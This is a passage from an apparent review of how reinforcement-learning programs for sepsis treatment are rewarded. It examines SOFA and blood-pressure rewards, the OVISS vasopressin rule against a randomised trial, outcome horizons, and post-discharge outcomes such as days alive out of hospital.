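De Grooth and colleagues collected 87 trials that reported both SOFA and mortality, with a median of 64 patients each. For each trial, they calculated the treatment's effects on SOFA and on the odds of death, then fitted a line through the resulting points. If SOFA were a good surrogate for mortality, treatments that lowered it more would also prevent more deaths, and the points would lie close to the line.

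| Form of SOFA | Trials | Slope of the line (95% confidence interval) | Variation in mortality effects explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 87 | 0.49 (0.17 to 0.82) | 9% |
| Score on a fixed day | 58 | 0.35 (−0.04 to 0.75) | 3% |
| Change from the first score | 25 | 0.70 (0.26 to 1.14) | 32% |

In many trials, the intervention group had a better SOFA score but more deaths, or a worse score but fewer deaths. De Grooth and colleagues conclude that change in SOFA is a reliable endpoint but the score on a fixed day is not. According to *The SOFA score*, the European Medicines Agency accepts a change in an organ-failure score as an endpoint in exploratory sepsis trials.

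This is only weak evidence for rewarding changes in SOFA over penalising its level, because the two slopes have widely overlapping confidence intervals and come from largely different trials. Randomisation also gives both groups about the same SOFA at the start, so in a large trial the difference between groups in SOFA change should nearly equal the difference in final SOFA.

If a learning program's rewards are not discounted, rewards for each change in SOFA add up to the difference between the starting and final scores. Two policies that treat the same patients therefore rank the same whether the reward is for the change in SOFA or for the final score. Penalising the SOFA score at every step is closer to using the average SOFA over a stay, which only three of the trials reported.

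De Grooth and colleagues also overstate the association between each SOFA point and mortality. They write that a one-point difference in SOFA change is associated with a doubling of the odds of death, but their slope of 0.70 is per standard deviation, which they give as 2.64 points. A one-point difference therefore corresponds to odds about 1.3 times as high (e^(0.70 ÷ 2.64)). At the trials' median mortality of 28%, that is five to six extra deaths per hundred patients, compared with 16 if the odds doubled.

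Even the corrected figure is more than ten times the 0.4 lives per hundred that a point of SOFA is worth in Raghu and colleagues' reward. But copying it into a reward formula would be a mistake, because in a trial of 64 people one group may by chance have both higher scores and more deaths, which creates a correlation between the two across trials even if no treatment had any effect.

Average SOFA also depends on how researchers handle deaths, which they explained in only a minority of the trials. Suppose 100 patients have an average SOFA of 8. If five patients who had scored 8 die and researchers score each death as 24, the average rises by 0.8, so SOFA tracks mortality partly because deaths are counted in the score. If the five who die had scored 16 and researchers leave them out, the average falls to about 7.6, and the treatment seems to have helped. De Grooth and colleagues therefore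 ask researchers who use SOFA in trials to state how they score deaths, report mortality too, and calculate how much of the effect on mortality the effect on SOFA explains. Researchers who build rewards from SOFA could do the same.

### Floors, ranges, changes and levels

The pressure trials count most clearly against a reward that rises with MAP without limit. Such a reward would have given the higher-pressure group a higher score in all three trials, because its MAP was between 6 and about 15 mmHg higher. None of the trials found fewer deaths in that group, and OPTPRESS found considerably more.

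A blood pressure floor with a steep penalty can push a program towards high pressures, even though averages of 70 and 85 both satisfy it, because blood pressure fluctuates. Suppose readings vary around their average with a standard deviation of 8 mmHg, and the reward subtracts a point for each mmHg below 65, as Drudi and colleagues' does. The expected penalty is then 1.3 points per step at an average of 70 and 0.1 at an average of 80, so aiming for 80 gains about 22 points over 18 steps. With survival at +100 and death at −100, that offsets 11 extra deaths per hundred patients, about as many as the high target caused in OPTPRESS.

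Rewarding blood pressure within a range fits the trials better. If pressures from 65 to 80 mmHg earn the full reward, SEPSISPAM's high-target patients, at 85 to 90, lose some of it, while its low-target patients, at 70 to 75, don't. In the 65 trial, both groups' averages lie inside the range, so a small penalty for vasopressor use would favour the group that got less. This reward would give the group with the lower death rate a higher score in all three trials, although in two of them the difference in deaths may be due to chance. It would not protect against a harmful drug like 546C88, which can bring the pressure into the range while reducing the norepinephrine dose.

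The current guideline strongly recommends a target of 65 mmHg over higher targets. SCCM adds that doctors can't hold a patient at exactly 65, so they should accept a range of about 5 mmHg around it and adjust vasopressors to stay there. For patients aged 65 or older, the guideline suggests a range of 60 to 65 mmHg, but this recommendation is weaker and has low certainty. A reward with a fixed lower limit of 65 would penalise a program for following that suggestion.

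For lactate, the panel prefers monitoring the decline to aiming for a normal value, and suggests capillary refill as an additional guide. This supports using the change in lactate rather than its level, but the evidence comes from doctors who combined the trend with everything else they knew about the patient. The Dutch trial suggests that lactate may be most useful as information. A program can include lactate in its description of the patient's state and learn to treat differently when it stays high, without being rewarded for lowering it.

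## A learned vasopressin rule and a randomised trial of earlier vasopressin

There is no settled norepinephrine dose at which doctors should add vasopressin for a patient with septic shock. Researchers have studied this question using reinforcement learning and, separately, a randomised trial, so recommendations from a learned rule can be compared with the results of a similar approach in hospitals.

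In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, known as OVISS, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) trained a program on 3,608 patients already on norepinephrine at five California hospitals. The program's only decision, made each hour, was whether to start vasopressin. Each patient's record ended after 120 hours, or earlier if the patient left the ICU, died there or had been off norepinephrine for 12 hours. A patient still on vasopressin could therefore count as recovered. Kalimouttou and colleagues then tested the learned rule on 628 other patients from the same hospitals and 10,217 from 227 other American hospitals.

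### What the program was paid for

OVISS used a combined reward with a discount factor of 0.99. The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, an appraisal on a website that reviews intensive-care studies, lists the weights:

| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Death, counted in the last hour of the record | −20 |
| Each hour survived | +1 |
| Lower lactate over the next six hours | +1 |
| MAP back to 65 mmHg or more over the next four hours, if it was below | +1 |
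| Lower SOFA over the next six hours | +3 |
| Lower norepinephrine dose over the next four hours | +1 |

A single hour can earn 7 points, so three very good hours more than offset the penalty for a death. The Bottom Line points out that a patient who moves to an ordinary ward after 24 hours gets the same score as one who dies in the ICU after 44, since 44 − 20 is also 24. With discounting, the patient who died scores slightly higher than the one who recovered, 22.8 against 21.4, counting only survival and death. A patient who stays in shock for all 120 hours and then dies scores about 64.

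*ABC’S of AI* raises the related objection that small rewards, such as the one for lowering a vasopressor dose, can add up over many steps until they outweigh the penalty for death. It calls for a further analysis in which this can't happen.

The rewards also depend on changes over the next several hours, which The Bottom Line criticises as double counting because Q-learning already takes the future into account. In an invented example, the program starts vasopressin at hour 10, when the patient is on 0.12 micrograms of norepinephrine per kilogram per minute. At hour 16 the doctors lower norepinephrine to 0.08 and keep it there. The original SOFA score, which ignores vasopressin, falls by one point. If the program recalculates SOFA every hour, the six steps from hour 10 to hour 15 together earn 18 reward points, because the score is lower six hours after each one. The lower norepinephrine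 dose earns 4 more. The total of 22 is more than the penalty for death, although only the mix of drugs has changed.

The same overlap can also favour waiting over starting vasopressin. If the doctors had lowered norepinephrine at hour 11, the step that started vasopressin would have earned only 4 of the 22 points, and the other 18 would have gone to the five hours before it, when the program was still waiting. The formula alone therefore doesn't determine whether the program would start vasopressin too early or too late.

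### Why vasopressin suits this reward

According to *Timing of vasoactive agents and corticosteroid initiation in septic shock*, studies have consistently found that vasopressin helps patients reach their blood-pressure target and reduces the dose of norepinephrine and similar drugs. Its effect on survival is much less clear. In VASST, a randomised trial with 778 patients, 35.4% of those given vasopressin as well as norepinephrine died within 28 days, compared with 39.3% of those given norepinephrine alone, a difference that could be due to chance. *Modulation of the Vasopressin System in Distributive and Cardiogenic Shock*, a 2026 review, reports that vasopressin reduced norepinephrine use in both VASST and a second trial, VANISH, without reducing deaths overall.

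Vasopressin can therefore improve the MAP, norepinephrine and SOFA terms of the reward even if the patient does not benefit. Surrogate endpoints in trials have the same problem. *ABC'S of AI* argues only that small rewards can accumulate. The claim that vasopressin would produce those rewards is inferred from the formula and the drug's known effects, and OVISS did not test it.

There is a case for rewarding a lower norepinephrine dose. High doses can disturb the heart's rhythm, damage heart muscle and weaken the immune response, so replacing some of the drug could help. VASST also provides some weak evidence for starting vasopressin early. Among patients on less than 15 micrograms of norepinephrine per minute, 26.5% died with vasopressin and 35.7% without it. For an 80 kg patient, that limit is about 0.19 micrograms per kilogram per minute, close to the dose at which the OVISS rule typically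 starts vasopressin. But this is a subgroup of a trial with no clear overall effect, and Kalimouttou and colleagues give a p-value of 0.10 for the difference between subgroups.

### What the rule advised

In the 10,217 patients from other hospitals, the rule called for vasopressin far more often than doctors gave it, and at an earlier stage of the illness:

| | Doctors | OVISS rule |
|---|---|---|
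| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Norepinephrine dose at the start (micrograms per kg per minute) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| SOFA at the start | 9 | 7 |
| Lactate at the start (mmol/L) | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| Hours since shock began | 5 | 4 |

All rows except the first give medians. The rule and the doctors differ greatly in who gets the drug, but their typical start times differ by only an hour.

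Weighted importance sampling put the rule's return 31 points above the doctors' (95% confidence interval 15 to 52). In the 628 patients from the original hospitals, the gain was 15 points, with an interval from −48 to 129. Kalimouttou and colleagues also report a gain for each component of the reward:

| Component | Gain over the doctors | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 29 | 27 to 34 |
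| MAP | 32 | 29 to 36 |
| SOFA | 28 | 21 to 37 |
| Norepinephrine dose | 35 | 26 to 49 |
| Lactate | 25 | 22 to 27 |

These five gains are hard to interpret as separate confirmations. With the same patients and weights, they should add up to the total of 31, but they add up to 149, so the scales must differ. The gain of 29 for death also can't come from the 20-point penalty for death alone, because preventing every death would gain at most 20 points per patient. It must include the points for hours survived or use another scale, so it can't be converted into a number of lives saved.

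The finding that attracted the most attention is based on hour-by-hour agreement between the doctors and the rule, adjusted for the patient's recorded condition and earlier treatment, and doesn't use the reward. Agreement was associated with lower odds of death in hospital (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). It was also associated with about half the odds of needing dialysis or a similar treatment, but not with any difference in the odds of needing a ventilator.

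The rule recommended vasopressin for 2,362 of the patients who received it, but only 338 of them (14%) started it in the recommended hour.

### Changing the weights, the steps and the discount

Kalimouttou and colleagues repeated the analysis with the same weight for every component of the reward, and the results were no longer statistically significant. (The Bottom Line says the weights were equal for everything except death. Either way, SOFA loses its triple weight.) The Bottom Line considers the original values arbitrary, and this result shows that they matter, but not which component was responsible. *ABC’S of AI* notes that equal weights make death count for even less, so the rule may have failed this test because the reward gave survival too little weight.

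At a discount factor of 0.99 per hour, a death two days away subtracts about 12 points. At 0.95, it subtracts less than 2, so the program learns mostly from the short-term rewards. Lowering the factor to 0.95 moved the odds ratio for death from 0.81 to 0.91, with a confidence interval (0.79 to 1.11) that included no effect. This is also some evidence that the death penalty improved the original rule. But the results lost statistical significance with two-hour steps too, a change with no obvious medical meaning, so part of the original finding may be luck in the choice of settings.

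### Other reasons for the lower death rate

If patients whose treatment matched the learned rule survived more often, either the rule's advice helped or matching treatment was more common among patients who were going to do better anyway. A badly designed reward can produce a bad rule, but it can't by itself produce this association.

The usual bias, that doctors give the most drugs to the sickest patients, would make the OVISS rule look worse, because it recommends vasopressin for nearly everyone. Other biases make it look better. Kalimouttou and colleagues suggest that doctors who start vasopressin early may also be watching the patient more closely. Doctors may withhold a second drug from someone they expect to die regardless, and that death would count as one where treatment disagreed with the rule. The records also didn't show the source of the infection or when doctors brought it under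 control.

Hospitals also differed widely in when they started vasopressin. Doctors at the Pittsburgh hospitals typically started it at a norepinephrine dose of 0.6 micrograms per kilogram per minute, and those in California at 0.14. Agreement with the rule therefore depends partly on where a patient was treated. When Kalimouttou and colleagues added hospital and unit characteristics to the Pittsburgh analysis, the odds ratio was 0.87 (confidence interval 0.75 to 1.01).

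They also calculated an *E-value*, which measures how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to explain the whole association. When deaths are common, the calculation first takes a square root to turn the odds ratio into an approximate risk ratio, R:

R = √(1 ÷ 0.81) = 1.11
E-value = R + √(R × (R − 1)) = 1.46

A factor that made both agreement with the rule and survival 1.46 times as likely could explain the result. The same calculation for the weaker end of the confidence interval, 0.91, gives 1.27. Prompt, suitable antibiotics could plausibly have an effect of that size, and *ABC’S of AI* lists them among the missing factors.

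A small study from November 2026 shows how easily this kind of comparison favours a rule. *Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock* (de Nadal, 2026) looked back at 155 patients in an ICU whose protocol was to start vasopressin once norepinephrine reached 0.25 micrograms per kilogram per minute, and not before. Hospital mortality was 30.6% among patients treated according to the protocol and 52.6% among the others. After adjustment, departing from the protocol was associated with 2.27 times the odds of death. This protocol would count more than half of the starts that OVISS recommends as premature, because they come at lower norepinephrine doses. Both rules therefore appear to save lives, even though they give many patients opposite advice. The study is far smaller than OVISS, and about two-thirds of the departures were patients who got no vasopressin despite high norepinephrine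 doses, so the rules agree on many of the most important cases. De Nadal warns that confounding could explain the result.

### The Intermountain trial

In October 2026, researchers at Intermountain Health in Salt Lake City reported a randomised trial in which earlier vasopressin did not improve survival, according to Europa Press' *Administrar antes un medicamento para el choque séptico no mejora la supervivencia* (2026). Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Septischer Schock* (2026), which covers the publication in JAMA, adds that other outcomes didn't improve either. The trial is almost certainly VASSPR, the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic trial, because the sponsor, drug and question match.

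*Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* (Peltan, Groat and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, which enrolled patients at thirteen hospitals in Utah and Idaho from February 2024 to the end of July 2025. Each hospital alternated monthly between two policies, with the first chosen at random. One policy was to start vasopressin once the other vasopressors reached the equivalent of 0.1 micrograms of norepinephrine per kilogram per minute, and the other set that threshold at 0.4. Patients kept the threshold in force when they entered the trial. This is called a *cluster-crossover* design because the researchers randomise hospitals (the clusters) and each hospital uses both policies.

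The design deals with the main weakness of OVISS. Every hospital contributes patients to both groups, so a hospital with better care can't make one threshold look better. Doctors couldn't choose a patient's threshold according to how ill the patient looked. They could still overrule the threshold, but the analysis keeps those patients in their assigned group. Peltan and colleagues also planned to adjust for SOFA without its circulation score, which depends on vasopressor doses.

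The main outcome was death within 28 days. The most important secondary outcome was the number of days free of dialysis or similar treatment, scored as −1 for patients who died. This outcome presumably did not improve either, even though OVISS had found its strongest association for dialysis.

Peltan and colleagues planned for about 2,050 patients, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 33.0% to 27.6%. They expected about 600 patients never to reach even the lower threshold, so the policy could not affect them. To produce the overall fall, mortality among the rest would have to drop by nearly eight percentage points, which is a large effect for a change in timing. If the odds ratio of 0.81 from OVISS applied to the whole trial, mortality would fall from 33.0% to 28.5%, and a trial of the planned size would detect this only about 65% of the time. Enrolment ran two months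 longer than planned, so the actual chance was probably somewhat higher. The trial is good evidence against a large benefit but weaker evidence against a small one.

### How far the trial bears on OVISS

No patient in the trial was treated according to the OVISS rule. The trial compared two fixed norepinephrine doses as thresholds for starting vasopressin, while the rule also uses SOFA, lactate and the time since shock began. A quarter of the rule's recommended starts came at a norepinephrine dose of 0.08 or less, below the trial's early threshold, and another quarter at 0.45 or more, above its late one. If some patients benefit from an early start and others from a late one, a rule that distinguished them could save lives even though neither threshold is better on average. Doctors could also depart from the assigned threshold, which would have made the two groups more alike and any true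 effect harder to detect.

The trial does test a simpler lesson that some readers drew from OVISS, that vasopressin should be started earlier. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, the critical-care doctor Natalie Achamallah says the study shows that outcomes are better with an earlier start, but not that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do. *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*, a 2026 review, also cites OVISS in support of starting vasopressin at lower norepinephrine doses.

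OVISS itself gave a reason to doubt this lesson. To check for bias, Kalimouttou and colleagues tested a rule they expected to show no effect, which started vasopressin in every patient two hours after the onset of shock. Treatment that agreed with this rule was not associated with fewer deaths (odds ratio 1.10, 95% confidence interval 0.94 to 1.30). If this is also read as a result about treatment, it fits the trial in suggesting that starting vasopressin early in everyone doesn't help.

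The gap between the two studies has several possible explanations. The OVISS rule may pick out the right patients, or confounding may have produced its odds ratio. The trial may also have missed a modest benefit. The reward also helped to determine which rule the program learned. If earlier vasopressin reduced norepinephrine doses in the trial, as it has in others, the norepinephrine and SOFA terms would have tended to favour the early group, although its patients were no more likely to survive. Training a second rule on survival alone, with the same patients and steps, would show how much of the advice to treat 87% of patients depends on the other rewards, but it would not remove the confounding.

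FindATrial's *Early versus standard timing of vasopressin for adults with septic shock* describes a second, smaller trial, a pilot at the Cleveland Clinic with about 300 patients in one ICU. Software in the electronic record randomly assigns each patient to early or standard vasopressin. The main aim is to find out whether the software can produce two groups that start the drug at different norepinephrine doses. The listing, last reviewed in June 2026, gives no results. If the method works, researchers could use similar software to test a learned rule by randomly assigning patients to the rule's advice or to usual care.

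## Follow-up studies: deaths after discharge and the outcome horizon

The Intermountain trial counted deaths up to day 28, while OVISS looked at deaths in hospital. A patient who goes home on day 10 and dies on day 20 is a death in the first study and a survivor in the second. Learning programs differ in the same way, and papers often run this time limit together with two others:

- The *treatment record* is the period from which the program sees measurements and doses.
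- The *discounting horizon* is how far ahead a reward still counts for much, given the discount factor and the length of a step.
- The *outcome horizon* is the date up to which deaths count.

### The three horizons in two sepsis programs

The AI Clinician's treatment record covers at most 72 hours around the onset of sepsis. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019), a reply to critics, gives an average of 14.4 four-hour steps, or about 58 hours. The outcome horizon is 90 days after ICU admission. If a patient dies on day 60, the program receives data from two or three days of treatment and then the −100 reward for the death, but nothing from the eight weeks in between.

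The discounting horizon hardly matters here, because the final reward comes at the end of the record, whatever the date of death.

The program's main test used a different outcome horizon from its training. The second database, from 128 American hospitals, had no data on survival at 90 days, so the developers counted deaths in hospital instead. They report that the method did well in MIMIC-III with either outcome, but we can't tell from this whether the two rewards led to the same advice.

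Raghu and colleagues used the same 72 hours but are inconsistent about the outcome. They describe a reward of +15 for surviving the ICU stay, but when describing the data they name death in hospital as the outcome of interest. The death rate suggests that they used death in hospital. In their cohort 12.9% of patients died, which is closer to the 11.3% who died in hospital in the AI Clinician's very similar cohort than to the 7.4% who died in the ICU.

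In *Machine learning-guided early treatment of sepsis*, Brant, Kennedy and colleagues (2021) rewarded survival at 90 days, although their records, from 14 Pennsylvania hospitals, end 48 hours after the onset of sepsis. The AI Clinician also combines a short record with a distant outcome.

### Deaths that a short horizon leaves out

In the AI Clinician's MIMIC-III cohort, 18.9% of patients died by day 90. About 39% of these deaths happened in the ICU, 21% elsewhere in the hospital and 40% after discharge. A reward for surviving the ICU stay would have counted about 60% of the patients who died by day 90 as successes. The true share is probably somewhat lower, because the developers excluded some patients who died soon after doctors stopped treatment.

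Some of the later deaths are expected, because hospitals discharge some patients who they think will die. For example, two hospitals might each treat 100 patients with sepsis, of whom 20 die within a month. The first hospital keeps all 20 until they die, so its in-hospital mortality is 20%. The second sends six of its 20 to a hospice and two to another hospital, so its in-hospital mortality is 12%, although just as many of its patients die.

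A learning program can wrongly infer from this that stopping vasopressors helps very sick patients survive. Doctors usually stop the drugs before a patient goes to a hospice, so the record shows a very sick patient, a dose of zero and then a reward for survival. The AI Clinician's developers excluded patients who had received vasopressors, were off them at the end of the record and died within 24 hours, but that rule doesn't catch a patient who dies in a hospice a week later. A 90-day horizon would count that death, but the reward would then penalise the decision to stop vasopressors, which may have been right for a patient who no longer wanted intensive care.

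The choice of horizon also depends on which deaths a database includes. MIMIC-III combines deaths in hospital with later deaths from US Social Security records. Its successor, MIMIC-IV, takes later deaths from Massachusetts state records and follows patients for up to a year after their last discharge. Both allow a reward based on 90-day survival, but a patient whose death never reached those records appears in the data as a survivor.

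### Sepsis or earlier illness

Later deaths are useful in a reward only if ICU treatment can affect them. Many people who get sepsis already have cancer, heart failure or diabetes, and might have died within the year even without it.

*Late mortality after sepsis* (Prescott, Osterholzer and colleagues, 2016) studied deaths between 31 days and two years after admission. It matched 960 Americans aged 65 or older who were hospitalized with sepsis to similar people who were not in hospital, and to patients admitted for other reasons, including infections without sepsis. In Medical Xpress' *Researchers set out to discover if the risk of death* (2016), Hallie Prescott concludes that earlier illness does not explain the high rate of late deaths, so treatment may be able to prevent more of them than doctors had thought.

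The review *Understanding Long-Term Outcomes Following Sepsis* reports that sepsis looks most harmful when researchers compare patients with the general population, and warns that unmeasured differences between the groups remain. It puts deaths in the year after the acute illness at 16.1% across 43 studies, but rates vary widely. A table in *Why Septic Patients Remain Sick After Hospital Discharge?* lists one-year death rates of 44.2% for an American group with an average age of 79 and 12.5% for an Australian group with an average age of 47.

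Newer data from Sweden allow a rough separation of the two causes. Lindström, Eriksson and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of community-acquired critical sepsis on long-term mortality and morbidity*, followed 10,072 patients who went to an ICU with sepsis straight from an emergency department. They compared them with 50,180 people of the same age, sex and county. About a third of the patients had none of the chronic diseases on a standard list. The right-hand column below comes from their counts of deaths and leaves out everyone who had died by day 90:

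| Group | Died by day 90 | Died between day 90 and one year |
|---|---|---|
| All patients with sepsis | 32% | 13.0% |
| Their comparison group | 1% | 2.5% |
| Patients with sepsis and no listed disease | 24% | 4.9% |
| Their comparison group | 0.1% | 0.7% |

Between day 90 and one year, patients with sepsis had about 10.5 more deaths per hundred than the comparison group. Among people with no listed disease, the difference was about four per hundred. Earlier illness seems to account for much, but not all, of these extra deaths. This split is approximate because the patients without listed diseases were also younger, and some had undiagnosed diseases.

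The extra risk is greatest early on. In another Swedish cohort, *Long-term Mortality and Hospital Readmissions Among Survivors of Sepsis in Sweden*, patients died at 58 times the rate of comparable people in the first month, three times the rate in the rest of the first year and 1.8 times the rate in years one to three. *The impact of post-operative sepsis on mortality after hospital discharge* follows patients who had been well enough for planned surgery. Among those who developed sepsis, 8.1% died within 90 days of going home and 13.5% within a year, compared with 1.5% and 3.8% of those who did not. A 90-day horizon covers most of the period in which sepsis itself is likely to kill.

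But a different dose of norepinephrine would not necessarily have prevented a death caused by sepsis. Cohort studies show that a short horizon misses many deaths. Because they compare people with and without sepsis, not patients with sepsis who got different treatments, they can't show how many of those deaths depend on what the program controls.

### Should a policy answer for deaths after discharge?

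Xu and colleagues think a reward should not count deaths after ICU discharge. They argue that a program can be held accountable only for outcomes within its control. If it is penalised for a death 60 days after discharge, it may wrongly learn that stabilising and discharging the patient was a mistake, and become too cautious. medR's own reward does not include deaths, and the survival and combined rewards they compared it with count only deaths before ICU discharge.

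Komorowski and colleagues chose 90 days because longer-term survival matters most to patients. They add that treatments that improve blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels have sometimes reduced survival. That is a good argument against rewarding physiology, but it doesn't favour day 90 over ICU discharge. In addition, SEPSISPAM, one of the trials they cite, found no clear difference in deaths. The stronger reply to Xu and colleagues is that early harm can cause later deaths, and that a short horizon rewards moving dying patients out of the unit.

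An invented example shows what is at stake. Two policies each treat 1,000 similar patients:

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in the ICU | 60 | 80 |
| Deaths in hospital after the ICU | 50 | 35 |
| Deaths after hospital, up to day 90 | 100 | 65 |
| All deaths by day 90 | 210 | 180 |
| Average reward (±100), ICU horizon | 88 | 84 |
| Average reward (±100), hospital horizon | 78 | 77 |
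| Average reward (±100), 90-day horizon | 58 | 64 |

Policy A may have higher survival at ICU discharge while policy B has higher survival at day 90. Whether the reward should use the longer horizon depends on why A's patients die after discharge.

Suppose first that A only postpones deaths, or moves dying patients to a ward or hospice. Twenty deaths then shift from the first row to the later ones, and the policies tie at day 90, so postponement alone can't make A worse than B at that point. The same is true if A rescues frail patients who die of cancer a month later, because those patients are also dead by day 90 under B.

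If A has more deaths than B by day 90, either A killed some patients who would have lived under B or the difference is due to chance. Extra fluid, for example, could cause such deaths by damaging the lungs or kidneys even as it keeps blood pressure up. Chance is also a possible explanation, because the gap is 30 deaths and chance typically shifts the difference by about 18 in groups of this size.

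Xu and colleagues have a point about unrelated deaths. In a fair comparison, these deaths don't favour either policy, but they add noise. At the death rates in the AI Clinician's cohort, detecting a given number of lives saved takes about 2.2 times as many patients at day 90 as at ICU discharge. Hospital records don't provide a fair comparison, so unrelated deaths can also bias the result. If doctors give less vasopressor to patients with advanced cancer, and the program's description of the patient doesn't include the cancer, those patients' later deaths will make low doses look dangerous.

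Their worry about discharge is less convincing. A patient who is ready for the ward might have a 4% risk of dying by day 90, whether they leave today or tomorrow. With rewards of ±100 and no discounting, both choices have an expected reward of 92, so keeping the patient has no advantage. Delay would score higher only if it lowered the risk, or if the program's estimate of the risk was wrong because it was based on too few cases.

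The short horizon gives a much stronger incentive in the other direction. Suppose another patient has a 60% risk of dying in the ICU with full treatment, no risk after that, and a 70% risk of dying within days if discharged now:

| Choice | Expected reward, ICU horizon | Expected reward, 90-day horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Continue treatment | −20 | −20 |
| Discharge now | +100 | −40 |

Under the ICU horizon, discharging this patient is the best possible decision. The danger is limited if a program sets only fluids and vasopressors, because it can't order a discharge. But this also weakens the argument from control, since such a program doesn't make the discharge decisions that Xu and colleagues want to protect. Their sepsis records end 48 hours after diagnosis, so a death in the ICU on day 20 is also outside the program's control, yet their reward counts it.

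In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) also object to the 90-day reward. Fluids and vasopressors correct low blood pressure within minutes or hours but don't treat the infection, so a program whose reward ignores blood pressure may never learn what the drugs do. They trained a similar program on 5,366 patients and describe one patient whose mean arterial pressure stayed below 65 mmHg for hours while the program advised no treatment.

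Komorowski and colleagues reply that the example comes from a different model and a single patient, whose own doctors had accepted a pressure of 50 for more than ten hours with little or no increase in vasopressor. One patient is weak evidence. The objection is really about the lack of intermediate rewards, and a reward for surviving the ICU stay would lack them too.

### Days alive and out of hospital in ARISE FLUIDS

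Survival at day 90 still doesn't distinguish a patient who goes home after a week from one who spends three months in hospital. Trials increasingly use *days alive and out of hospital*, which combines death, the length of the first stay and any readmissions in one number.

*Vasopressors or Fluids in Early Septic Shock* (Peake, Macdonald and colleagues, 2026) reports ARISE FLUIDS, a randomised trial at 51 hospitals in Australia, New Zealand and Ireland that used this measure as its main outcome. According to NephJC's *ARISE FLUIDS* (2026), restricting fluid had not reduced mortality in earlier trials, which raised the question of whether mortality alone captures the whole effect of early treatment.

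Doctors gave one group vasopressors immediately and little further fluid, and gave the other group more fluid first. Over 24 hours, the first group received a median of 1.1 litres of fluid and the second 2.2 litres. The AI Clinician's advice also tended towards less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave, so the trial tests the general direction of that advice, but not its choices for individual patients.

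The main outcome was the same in both groups, a median of 76 days (95% confidence interval for the difference, −2.7 to 2.7). The deaths were less even. The percentages here are shares of all patients in each group:

| Deaths | Early vasopressors | More fluid | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the ICU | 32 (6.7%) | 28 (5.8%) | 0.8 |
| In hospital | 60 (12.5%) | 46 (9.5%) | 2.9 |
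| By day 28 | 62 (12.9%) | 48 (10.0%) | 2.9 |
| By day 90 | 79 (16.4%) | 69 (14.4%) | 2.0 |

An intensive-care doctor commenting on Peake and colleagues' paper wrote that the main outcome "hides" a higher death rate in the vasopressor group, but noted that the difference was not statistically significant. The relative risk of death by day 90 was 1.14 (confidence interval 0.85 to 1.54), which is compatible with either a modest benefit or serious harm from early vasopressors. Peake and colleagues consider mortality similar in the two groups.

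The commentator is right about the arithmetic. The trial gave every patient who died by day 90 a score of 0 and compared medians. If nine hypothetical patients had scores of 0, 40, 60, 72, 76, 79, 81, 83 and 84 days, the median would be 76, and it would still be 76 if everyone below it died. Peake and colleagues also repeated the analysis with a score of −1 for death, but that can't solve the problem, because the patients who died were already at the bottom of the ranking.

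A learning program would handle the same outcome differently, because it maximises an average. In the nine patients, the extra death lowers the average by 4.4 days. But shorter hospital stays can offset deaths in that average. If there are two extra deaths per hundred patients and each removes 76 days, the average falls by about 1.5 days, and a policy could make up for that by sending everyone home a day and a half sooner. A designer who uses this reward has decided that one life is worth 76 days out of hospital. The trial had enough patients to detect a difference of seven days, which deaths alone would produce only if there were about nine extra per hundred.

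Days out of hospital can also include time in a rehabilitation unit or nursing home, so a reward based on them would give full credit for a transfer to a nursing home. Peake and colleagues separately counted days at the patient's usual residence, excluding rehabilitation units and new nursing-home stays. The median was 76 days on both measures, but a quarter of patients had 46 days or fewer at their usual residence, compared with 55 or fewer out of hospital.

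Organ-support-free days share a flaw with SOFA because both count treatment as well as illness. The vasopressor group had slightly fewer days free of vasopressors (difference −0.2, confidence interval −0.5 to −0.1), but this is hardly evidence of harm, since the protocol told doctors to start the drugs immediately. The same group came off vasopressors sooner, after a median of 22 hours instead of 30, and left the ICU after 59 hours instead of 69. Peake and colleagues warn against reading these times as benefits to patients, because the assigned treatment directly influenced the times. A program that chooses doses but not discharges can therefore still change when a patient leaves the ICU, and so how long deaths count under an ICU horizon.

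### Function after discharge in SHAMROC

None of these measures shows whether a survivor can think clearly, walk or live independently. *Effects of an early restrictive versus liberal fluid strategy* (Jorda, Gelbenegger and colleagues, 2026) reports SHAMROC, a follow-up of patients from CLOVERS, an American trial that compared giving less or more fluid for low blood pressure in sepsis. Researchers measured memory and reasoning, disability, mobility and quality of life at six and twelve months.

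As with average SOFA, leaving out the dead could make a harmful treatment look good, so SHAMROC used *trimmed means*. Researchers using this method usually rank the dead below all survivors, remove the worst half of each group and compare the averages of the rest. As long as fewer than half of each group have died, trimming removes all the dead, and in a group with more deaths, more of the survivors with poor outcomes stay in the average. At six months, SHAMROC's analysis included 431 survivors and 271 people who had died.

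The groups did not differ on any measure at either time. For quality of life, on a scale where 1 is full health, the difference at six months was −0.01 (confidence interval −0.07 to 0.06). This makes a large effect on the better half of patients unlikely, but the method gives little information about survivors in the worse half, whom treatment may affect most. SHAMROC also included only 898 of the 1,563 patients in CLOVERS, and researchers lost contact with 196 of those.

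Function after discharge would be closer to what patients want than any reward used in the sepsis programs so far, but it would also be the hardest to learn from. SHAMROC had only a few hundred survivors, far fewer than the number of stays in the usual training records, and hospital databases such as MIMIC don't contain these follow-up tests. For now, researchers could more realistically use the tests to judge a finished policy in a trial, with deaths reported separately.
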